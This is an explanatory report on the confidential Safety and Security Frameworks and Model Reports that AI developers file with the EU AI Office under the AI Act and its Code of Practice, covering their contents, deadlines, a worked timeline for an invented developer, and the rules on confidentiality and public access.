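# The confidential safety frameworks and model reports that AI developers send to the EU AI Office

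## The law, the Code and the developers who signed it

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the most capable AI models under the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and has applied in stages since. The Office's main evidence on how dangerous these models are is in documents that the developers write and the public cannot read.

Developers send the AI Office two such documents. The Safety and Security Framework (the Framework) sets out how a developer assesses, accepts and reduces serious risk across its models. The developer must give the AI Office an unredacted copy and every later update (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). The Safety and Security Model Report (the Model Report) applies the Framework to a single model and gives the developer's case for releasing it. The developer files one for each model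 that the rules cover, normally by the time the model becomes available in Europe.

The AI Act sets out developers' duties in a few broad sentences and does not mention safety frameworks or model reports. A separate text, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), describes the required documents in detail, but it applies only to companies that chose to sign it. The Act binds every developer that offers a covered model in the EU, whether or not it signed the Code.

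### Which models the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The models behind ChatGPT are an example. As a rule of thumb under the European Commission's guidelines, a model qualifies if training it took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

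Most general-purpose models carry only light duties, and the heavier ones fall on those "with systemic risk". Under the legal definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the chain of companies that build on a model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

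High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. That would be hard to apply without testing every model, so the Act also sets a compute threshold. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces Article 51 as amended in July 2026. Under that article, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, a hundred times the figure for counting as general-purpose.

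A developer can count and forecast operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do, so early notification is possible. A recital to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces with Article 52, gives the developer two weeks to notify the AI Office after a model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that the model will.

Compute is only a proxy for capability, and Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. It can also change the threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation.

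Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the ordinary documentation duties, but this exemption does not cover systemic-risk models. The Act applies to providers (its word for the companies that develop a model and offer it under their own name) wherever they are established, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It therefore covers the American companies that make most of the models at issue. The definition of a general-purpose model, however, excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market, which means making them available in the EU for the first time.

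### The four duties of Article 55

All providers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with the exemption for some open-source releases. Article 55(1) adds four duties for systemic-risk models. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm;
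- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at the level of the whole Union, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track and document serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

The four duties are binding but very general. They don't specify how much testing is enough, or how dangerous a model may be before its developer has to hold it back. The Code covers the process in more detail but also leaves much of the standard to the company. Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, justifies them in its Framework, and uses them to judge its own model. An outsider who wanted to check a release decision would therefore need to know the company's criteria as well as its test results.

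### What signing the Code gives a developer

Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting of the Code from July 2024. More than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society and national governments took part, and the drafters worked through over 1,600 written submissions, according to a European Commission question-and-answer page. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its third chapter, Safety and Security, is relevant only to the small number of providers with systemic-risk models. The Framework and the Model Report both come from the Safety and Security chapter.

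According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on an approved code to show that they meet the four duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard written by European standards bodies at the Commission's request. Meeting that standard will create a presumption of conformity with whatever duties it covers, which the Act does not grant for following the Code.

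According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a company that signs the Code signals that it intends to adhere to it. The practical benefit is that the Commission then focuses its enforcement on whether the company does adhere. A company that does not sign has to show compliance by other adequate means and report those means to the AI Office. In its guidance on signing, the Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's own measures with those in the Code. It also warns that such companies may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will understand less about what they are doing. A non-signatory may therefore well send the AI Office safety documents too, but it does not have to write them as a Framework or a Model Report.

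The Commission is firm that the Code creates no obligations of its own. It seems to follow that a signatory whose Model Report is late or thin has fallen short of the Code, but that whether it has also broken the law depends on the wording of Article 55. The Commission also lets any signatory withdraw its signature at any time.

### The signatories

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported on 1 August that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's list has since changed, and in September 2026 it had 21 signatories to the whole Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. The other twelve are ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, LINAGORA, Bria AI, Black Forest Labs, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta.

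The Commission does not indicate which of these companies make systemic-risk models. Signing the safety chapter is little evidence that a company makes one, since companies with no such model and no plan to build one may also sign. Article 52(6) of the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. That list would show which companies make them, but no such list appears to be public.

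The names therefore have to be inferred. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make the strongest models on general release, so they almost certainly meet the definition. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI probably do too, because each trains its own large general-purpose models, though the Commission has not said publicly that any of the three has crossed the threshold. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists a similar group as the Code's notable signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. IBM and Cohere are harder to place. The safety chapter probably has little practical effect on most of the other signatories, which are smaller or more specialised developers.

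xAI, which makes the Grok models and very likely belongs in the same group, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta, which makes the Llama models, announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, as the French lawyer Corinne Khayat recounts, and it was still absent from the list in September 2026.

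The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are implementing it. This officially confirms that the system is in use. The Commission evidently knows who these providers are, but it does not name them there or assess the quality of their documents.

### When the duties and the powers began

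Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to comply with the Act as soon as they place a new general-purpose model on the EU market. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later, on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

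If a model was on the EU market before 2 August 2025, its developer has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply with the law. Two equally capable models released a few days apart in the summer of 2025 can therefore be under different obligations in late 2026, and a missing Model Report for the older one does not necessarily mean its developer has failed to comply.

The EU has since amended the AI Act without changing these dates. The amending law is the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Lawmakers rushed it through to postpone the deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category with its own rules, before the original date of 2 August 2026 arrived. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

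Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives the amended wording. The rules for general-purpose models in Chapter V of the Act still apply from 2 August 2025, while Article 101, on fines for their providers, still applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. The deadline for older models is still 2 August 2027. An online copy of the *EU AI Act* from before the amendment has the same provision for Chapter V and Article 101, word for word.

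### The first-year promise

The duties began three weeks after the Code was published, which gave signatories very little time to write a Framework, let alone rebuild their security. The Commission responded with an assurance for the first year, which it worded in two different ways.

According to the general questions and answers on the Code, if signatories did not carry out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office would not consider them to have broken the Code and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". It would treat them as acting in good faith and work with them towards full compliance. The guidance on signing is more guarded. It says the AI Office "will not necessarily" consider a signatory that has not yet carried out every commitment to have broken the Code, which leaves the Office some discretion. It gives cybersecurity as an example of work that may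 take time.

Neither version suspended the law. Article 55 applied throughout the year, and in its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission told developers that they had to comply and that it expected them to collaborate informally with the AI Office's technical staff. The Commission calls these exchanges technical compliance dialogues, and says it received information from developers and discussed with them how to improve their risk assessments. But the AI Office had said it would be lenient and had no power to fine anyone, so the lack of public criticism before August 2026 is weak evidence that the first filings were good.

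The Commission said in advance that this arrangement would end on 2 August 2026, when it would start enforcing full compliance, including through fines. It still describes the dialogues as its first choice, with its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler.

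## What the two documents must contain and when they are due

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments for developers of systemic-risk models. Commitment 1 requires the Framework and Commitment 7 requires the Model Report. Most of the others describe the work that the two documents report on, such as testing a model or protecting it from theft.

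The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text. This probably helps explain why the Code asks for so much detail. Smaller companies may shorten their Model Reports to suit their size and capacity.

### What a Framework contains

A Framework covers the whole company. Under Measure 1.1 of the Code, it should contain a high-level description of everything the developer does, or plans to do, to assess and reduce systemic risk, followed by several specific items.

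The most important of these are the risk tiers. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For each risk, the developer must divide the possible levels of danger into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The Code does not set the number of tiers or where each one begins. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and may use criteria other than tiers for those.

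The Framework must explain how the developer uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method works. The developer must judge the risks both separately and together. It must also leave a safety margin, because a model may improve after testing, the tests may miss some of its abilities, and users may get around its safeguards. If the risks are not acceptable, the developer must not go ahead. It must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

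Commitment 4, which contains this rule, has no exception for competitive pressure, but some companies want one. A "marginal-risk" clause in a Framework covers cases where a developer might proceed because a competitor has already released something potentially unsafe. Signatories discussed these clauses with the AI Office on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The AI Office told them to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, so it evidently accepts them within limits.

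For each tier, the Framework must describe in broad terms which safeguards the developer would need once a model reached it. It must also include an estimate of when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must state its assumptions and uncertainties. If developers take these estimates seriously, the AI Office gets some warning of dangerous capabilities before they exist.

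Developers must keep testing between full assessments, using lighter and often automated evaluations. The Framework must name the trigger points for these tests and justify them. The Code suggests basing them on measures such as elapsed time, training compute or wider access, but developers choose which to use. The Framework must also explain whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed with a model, and if so, by what process.

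Another item is who in the company is responsible for what. Measure 8.1 names four responsibilities: overseeing the management of systemic risk, managing the risks directly, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board assurance that it is adequate. Companies can organise this as they like, but the Code describes one arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient:

- a board committee or independent body oversees the process;
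- executives who run research or products manage the risks that their own work creates;
- an executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them;
- a head of internal audit, or someone similar, reports to the board on whether it all works.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a legal analysis of this measure and a detailed checklist. It focuses on Measure 8.1 as the part most in need of clarification. The Commission published it on 28 October 2026, more than a year after the first signatories had to start allocating these roles.

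Finally, the Framework must describe how the developer will update it. Each new version needs a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why. The developer must review the Framework at least every 12 months, counted from the day it places a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework is no longer adequate or is not being followed.

The review covers whether the Framework suits the company's models now and over the next 12 months, and whether the company has followed it, including every lapse since the last review and the reasons for each. The Code requires signatories to send in only the Framework and its updates. It does not list the review among the documents they must deliver, so the AI Office may have to ask for it if it wants to see the lapses.

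### METR's example Framework

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) to show what a completed Framework might look like. It takes the perspective of a hypothetical developer, and no company has to follow it. METR wrote the August 2025 version to match the final Code and revised it in November.

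The cyber tier shows how a developer can make a vague danger measurable. METR describes the danger as a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. Under METR's test, a model reaches the tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

Before developing such a model, the company would need security strong enough to stop most attackers from stealing it, a standard METR takes from a scale published by the research organisation RAND. Before releasing it, the company would have to verify the identity of anyone who wanted to use its advanced hacking abilities, monitor for misuse, and train the model to refuse harmful requests. In November, METR added a second tier, set at 40 hours of expert work, that would require tighter limits on access and protection against sophisticated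 state-level attackers.

The weapons tier covers models that make it significantly more likely that non-experts could build or use a chemical or biological weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. Because there is no simple test for this, METR presumes that a model has reached the tier if it does as well on related benchmarks as three 2025 models (Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) whose developers had already taken precautions against this risk. METR excludes radiological weapons because it expects them to kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because the materials are hard to get. The Code's definition of the risk includes both, so a signatory that copied this tier would have to justify leaving them out.

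Parts of the sample are blank. METR gives trigger points, such as every doubling of effective compute, but leaves the developer to justify them. It also leaves spaces for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the timeline estimates. These gaps are natural, since a hypothetical company has no forecasts of its own. The missing tier for harmful manipulation is more notable, because the Code requires a measurable tier for this risk too. METR lists possible safeguards but does not try to define the tier, perhaps because nobody has a good measure yet.

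According to METR's log of changes, the final Code is less specific about trigger points than the third draft, has weaker publication requirements, and no longer refers to particular cybersecurity standards. But it also adds a duty to consider overall risk and calls for more detail in Model Reports.

In the November version of its sample, METR writes that it does not believe the example is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. Commitment 1 requires a "state-of-the-art" Framework, and the Code's glossary defines that term as going beyond best practice. By METR's own account, then, a company that filed the sample unchanged would not meet Commitment 1.

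### What a Model Report contains

A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market. The signatory identifies the risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The Model Report documents this process for the AI Office.

The report first describes the model's architecture, abilities and tendencies, how the company trained it and on what data, and how it differs from the company's other models. It must also cover how people use the model and are likely to use it, including any use in building or supervising other AI models. The developer must explain which principles it intends the model to follow, whose instructions should take priority and which topics the model should refuse. This explanation must include the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives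 before a user types anything.

The central part is the developer's reasons for proceeding. Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and to explain how it reached its decision. The developer must also name the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and should normally update the report if one of them occurs.

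Measure 7.3 requires the evidence to include every test result relevant to the risks, with enough information to interpret it. Samwald and colleagues ask developers to explain how they ran and scored each test, how the model compared with humans where that applies, and how they brought out the model's full abilities. The report must also compare the risks that remain with safeguards in place to the risks from the model at its full ability. The developer can express its risk estimates in numbers or in words such as "moderate".

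Because test scores alone can mislead, the Code requires at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. For example, a model may do badly on a dangerous task because it refused to try or because the test software failed, and its developer could then wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability. Testers also need enough time, and the Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

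The developer must describe all its safeguards and their limitations. It must also state which attackers its security measures aim to keep out. The Code requires this list to include at least insiders and outside groups without state backing. The glossary counts AI models as possible insiders and describes such an outside group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend on the operation. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can already download.

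Outside experts normally have to test the model as well. They must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management. A signatory can do without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days, but it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty. The Model Report must include or link to any available reports from these evaluators and from outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. If the developer used no external evaluators, it has to explain why.

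In a Model Report, the developer also has to outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, how future models may differ, and what new safeguards it plans. Under Measure 7.5, the developer also reports anything that could materially change the risks the Code deals with, such as a new way of making models more capable or signs that a model's written reasoning has become harder for humans to follow. This gives the AI Office technical news it might not get from published research.

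### How the documents reach the AI Office

The first filing is a notice to the Commission, due within two weeks, that a model meets or will meet the compute threshold of 10^25 operations. The Act requires this notice, not the Code. *Article 52*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the developer argue in the same notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The threshold may change, since the European Commission describes it as under review.

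All the other deadlines below come from the Code. A signatory must confirm its Framework no later than four weeks after the notice or two weeks before it places the model on the market, whichever comes first. "Confirmed" means that the Framework has received the approvals required under the company's own governance procedures. The company then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. If the company meets these deadlines, the AI Office should have the Framework at least a week before the release, barring public holidays.

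The Model Report is due by the time of release, so the AI Office might not receive it until that day. The Code does not require developers to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing a model.

A developer can also deliver the full report up to 15 business days late to avoid holding up a release, but only if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the reasons for proceeding and any changes to the wider risk landscape, but it can omit the test results and the description of safeguards. People in Europe could therefore be using a model for about three weeks while the AI Office has the developer's argument that it is safe but not the supporting data.

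Model Reports must also be unredacted, unless national security laws that apply to the company require it to remove material. This exception probably matters most for tests involving classified knowledge, such as details of nuclear weapons. The Code has no such exception for Frameworks.

The European Commission requires signatories to send both documents through EU SEND, a secure file-transfer platform. Non-signatories also use it to send their own compliance reports.

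### Updates and the six-month review

A developer must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety is no longer sound. The Code's examples include further training that materially changes the model's abilities, access to new tools, a serious incident or near miss, and new research that casts doubt on the original tests.

How quickly the developer must act depends on what prompted the update. If it deliberately changes the model, it must finish a new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time", which the Code does not define. The developer should then send the update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it, although the 15-day extension is available here too. Because the developer decides when to confirm an update, the five-day limit does little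 to make a slow developer finish sooner.

If a model is among the developer's most capable on the market, the developer must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, based on a new full assessment. The developer can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk the developer has identified.

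### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

Developers often release a smaller, cheaper or slightly altered version of a model they have already assessed. Under Appendix 2 of the Code, they can skip some of the work if the new model is no riskier than a "safe reference model".

A model can serve as a reference if it has been through a full assessment, the developer found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025 can also serve, so a developer could compare a new model with one that the AI Office has never received a report on. This should matter less over time, because new flagship models will usually outperform the old ones. The developer must also know any reference model well and have no other reason to think it unsafe.

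The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk;
- the developer knows of no other difference, such as a weaker safeguard, that could materially increase the risk.

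The developer makes this judgement itself, and separately for each risk. A new model might be similarly safe for manipulation but not for cyberattacks.

If a model counts as similarly safe for a given risk, the developer does not need to have independent experts test it for that risk before release or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-month update. A similarly safe model does not need a public summary either. METR's sample also allows lighter testing and simpler reporting for such models. The developer must still justify in the Model Report its claim that the conditions are met. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped.

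### A worked example

Larkfield, an invented company, has signed the Code and is training its first systemic-risk model, Lark 1. It later releases a more capable successor, Lark 2, and then a minor update, Lark 2.1. The Code's glossary does not define "business day", so the dates below count Monday to Friday as business days.

| Date | What happens or falls due | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 January 2027 | Larkfield learns that Lark 1 will pass the compute threshold | |
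| 25 January 2027 | Last day to notify the Commission, and Larkfield does so | Article 52(1) |
| 22 February 2027 | Last day to confirm the Framework | Measure 1.1 |
| 1 March 2027 | Last day to send the Framework, if Larkfield confirmed it on 22 February | Measure 1.4 |
| 1 June 2027 | Lark 1 goes on the EU market and its Model Report is due | Measure 7.7 |
| 22 June 2027 | Latest date for the full report, if Larkfield qualifies for the delay | Measure 7.7 |
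| 1 December 2027 | Six-month update for Lark 1, unless an exception applies | Measure 7.6 |
| 15 December 2027 | Lark 2 goes on the EU market and its Model Report is due | Measure 7.7 |
| 1 March 2028 | Larkfield releases Lark 2.1 | Appendix 2 |
| 1 June 2028 | Yearly review of the Framework | Measure 1.3 |
| 15 June 2028 | Six-month update for Lark 2, unless an exception applies | Measure 7.6 |

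Larkfield also has to confirm its Framework by 18 May 2027, two weeks before it releases Lark 1, but the February deadline comes first. If a company notified the Commission shortly before a release, the two-week deadline would come first. For testers to have 20 business days with Lark 1, they need access by about the start of May.

If Larkfield delivered the full Model Report on 1 June, the update for Lark 1 would be due on 1 December, but Larkfield could skip it because Lark 2 is due out two weeks later. If Lark 2 were delayed to February, that exception would no longer apply and Lark 1 would need its update, unless another exception did. The Code does not address such delays.

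Larkfield must notify the Commission separately about Lark 2. If it learns on 1 September 2027 that the new model will pass the threshold, it has until 15 September to do so. It can keep its existing Framework as long as that is up to date. But if Lark 2 reaches the highest cyber tier, Larkfield must define a higher tier and send the AI Office the revised Framework within five business days of confirming the revision. Lark 2 cannot count as similarly safe for cyberattacks, so independent experts have to test it for that risk. They don't have to test it for manipulation if it is no better at that than Lark 1 and meets the other conditions.

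Lark 2.1 is Lark 2 with some further training to make its answers clearer. In its November sample, METR quotes Commission guidelines under which everything a developer builds from the same large training run belongs to the same model. Lark 2.1 is therefore a new version of Lark 2 and needs no separate notice. Larkfield runs the benchmarks, finds no higher scores and no new dangers, and treats Lark 2.1 as similarly safe for every risk, with Lark 2 as the reference model.

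Larkfield then needs no external evaluators for Lark 2.1. The justification belongs in a Model Report, so Larkfield would be wise to add it to the report on Lark 2. If it confirms the addition on 1 March 2028, the AI Office should receive it by 8 March. No update is due on 15 June for either version, because Lark 2 has not changed and Lark 2.1 is similarly safe. This could all change if Larkfield gave Lark 2.1 control of a web browser, which Lark 2 never had. If browser control materially increased any of the risks, Larkfield would have to finish a full assessment and an updated Model Report before release.

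## Why the documents are confidential and who can ask to see them

Two sets of EU rules determine who else can read the documents a developer sends to the AI Office. The AI Act restricts what officials may pass on. Regulation 1049/2001, a general law on access to documents, gives the public a right to ask for any document the Commission holds, including those received from companies. No court appears to have ruled on how the two apply together to AI safety documents.

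### The confidentiality rule

Article 55(3), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies the confidentiality rules of Article 78 to any information or documentation obtained under Article 55, including trade secrets. Signatories send Frameworks and Model Reports to show that they meet Article 55, so the clause almost certainly covers these documents. It should also cover whatever a non-signatory sends to show compliance by other means.

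The EU AI Act's *Article 78* binds the Commission, national market surveillance authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must respect the confidentiality of what they obtain in their work so as to protect, in particular:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code;
- the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits;
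- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

The first item has an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which include revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

Article 78 protects these interests without making whole documents secret. Some paragraphs of a Model Report, such as a general account of how the company organises risk assessment, may be hard to fit under any of the five headings. The article also leaves developers free to publish their own reports.

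Authorities may request only the data they strictly need to assess risks and use their powers. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it as soon as they no longer need it. The duty to delete could eventually make it hard to compare a company's predictions with what happened, because the AI Office might no longer have the document.

Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to Eduverse's copy of the amended Act, so it covered the first filings. Some online copies of the article give its starting date as 2 August 2026.

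### Who may read the documents

AI Office staff can read the filings because checking them is part of their job. Like other EU officials, they have a treaty duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave.

The Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) applies both Article 78 and the treaty duty to them. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess the expert's security arrangements and consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This could leave fewer experts to choose from, because many of the people best able to test these models have worked with the companies that make them. The regulation is about evaluating models, but a contractor who only helped the AI Office read developers' filings would still come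 under Article 78, as a person involved in applying the Act.

The Scientific Panel has narrower access. It has up to 60 members, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act (2024), the panel can make a substantiated request for information, and the Commission may then ask the developer for it if the panel needs it for its tasks and the request is proportionate. The European Commission's *Article 17 Conditions for granting access to the received documentation or information* (2025) limits access to the panel member leading the work and the appointed contributors, for a limited time and through a secure channel, so most of the panel would never see the developer's response.

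The rules are less specific for national authorities. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* lets them obtain a model's ordinary technical documentation through the AI Office when they strictly need it for their supervisory tasks, but this provision does not cover Frameworks or Model Reports. However, Article 78 preserves the Commission's and member states' existing rights to exchange information and issue warnings, so the AI Office could probably share a safety document with a national authority that had a good reason to see it. The Commission may also exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement between them guarantees adequate confidentiality.

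A rival company's lawyers might also see a filing. If the Commission sends a developer preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, the developer may ask for access to the case file. The developer receives the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. A small number of its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, but they may not show it to the developer. The file could include a competitor's Model Report if the Commission had put one there, although the Commission can withhold documents in exceptional circumstances.

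### How to ask for a copy

Regulation 1049/2001 covers documents that EU institutions receive as well as those they write. Any EU citizen, and any person or organisation based in the EU, can apply to see them without giving a reason.

The European Commission (2024) set out the procedure in rules it adopted in December 2024. Applicants write through an online portal, by post or by email, and the Commission has 15 working days to reply, or 30 if the request is complex. Unless the answer is clear, it must consult the company that wrote the document and give it at least five working days to respond. The company cannot veto disclosure, and if it does not respond, the Commission decides without it.

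The Commission can refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The exception for public security applies even if there is such an interest, and it would probably cover any part of a Model Report that described how a model could help someone make a pathogen. If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest.

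An applicant who is refused access has 15 working days to file a confirmatory application, which asks the Commission's Secretary-General to review the refusal. If that fails, the applicant can go to the EU's General Court, which can annul the refusal, or to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions but cannot overrule them.

Someone who only wants to know which companies have filed which documents may have better luck, depending on how they word the request. The Commission must refuse a request that would require it to create a new document, such as a list it has never compiled. But when it refuses access to existing documents, it should list them at least by category, in enough detail for the applicant to contest the refusal. Asking for every Model Report received by a certain date might therefore reveal something about the filings even if the Commission released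 none of the reports. The Commission can leave out this list if identifying the documents would itself harm a protected interest. It would be hard to argue that naming the models causes such harm, because the Commission is supposed to publish their names under Article 52(6).

There appears to be no public record of anyone requesting a Framework, a Model Report or a list of filings, or of any Ombudsman or court case about such a request. Someone may still have asked. The European Commission's rules provide for publishing decisions on confirmatory applications, which ask it to reconsider a refusal, so a refusal that nobody contested could easily go unnoticed.

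### The presumption of secrecy

Normally, the Commission has to read a requested document and decide which parts it can release. For some categories, such as merger and state aid files, the EU courts let it presume that disclosure would do harm, so it can refuse without examining each document.

The December 2024 rules list these categories, including documents in procedures under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the largest technology companies. The list also includes "comparable administrative procedures". The AI Act is not on the list, but the Commission could argue that its supervision of AI models is comparable. An applicant would then have to show an overriding public interest in a document without having read it.

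Critics dispute the legal basis for these presumptions. EU Law Analysis (2025) argued that they put a large part of the Commission's key activities beyond public access and are hard to reconcile with Regulation 1049/2001. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* adds that no court had recognised a presumption for the two digital laws when the Commission adopted its list, although an internal briefing note described the list as codifying existing case law. According to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*, two challenges to the rules were before the General Court in November 2025, one brought by the environmental law group ClientEarth.

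The closest precedent for a request to see an AI safety document is a dispute over a risk report from the social media platform X. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, including illegal content and harm to children, and to report the results to the Commission. X filed its first report on 14 September 2023, and a journalist asked the Commission for it 12 days later.

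In November 2023, the Commission refused access to the report, citing the need to protect X's commercial interests. The next month, it opened a formal investigation into X, based partly on the report. The Commission refused access again in June 2024, this time also citing the need to protect that investigation. The journalist complained to the Ombudsman, whose staff inspected the report. In November 2025, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found that refusing access on the basis of a general presumption against disclosure was maladministration. She recommended that the Commission assess the report's contents and give the widest access possible, including to passages that X had removed from a version it published in the meantime.

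The Commission did not accept the recommendation. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) closed the case on 7 May 2026 and confirmed the finding of maladministration. More than two and a half years after the request, the Commission had still not released any of the report. Such a delay would be worse for a Model Report, because the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

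The Ombudsman's reasoning would be of only limited help to someone seeking an AI safety document. She relied mainly on the DSA's requirement that platforms publish their risk reports, which meant X could not expect its whole report to stay secret. She contrasted this with merger and state aid law, under which outsiders have no right to see the Commission's file. The AI Act looks more like merger law in this respect, because Article 55(3) makes the documents subject to confidentiality and the Act does not require developers to publish their safety reports. The Code calls for public summaries under certain conditions, but it is voluntary, and a summary can leave out most of the original.

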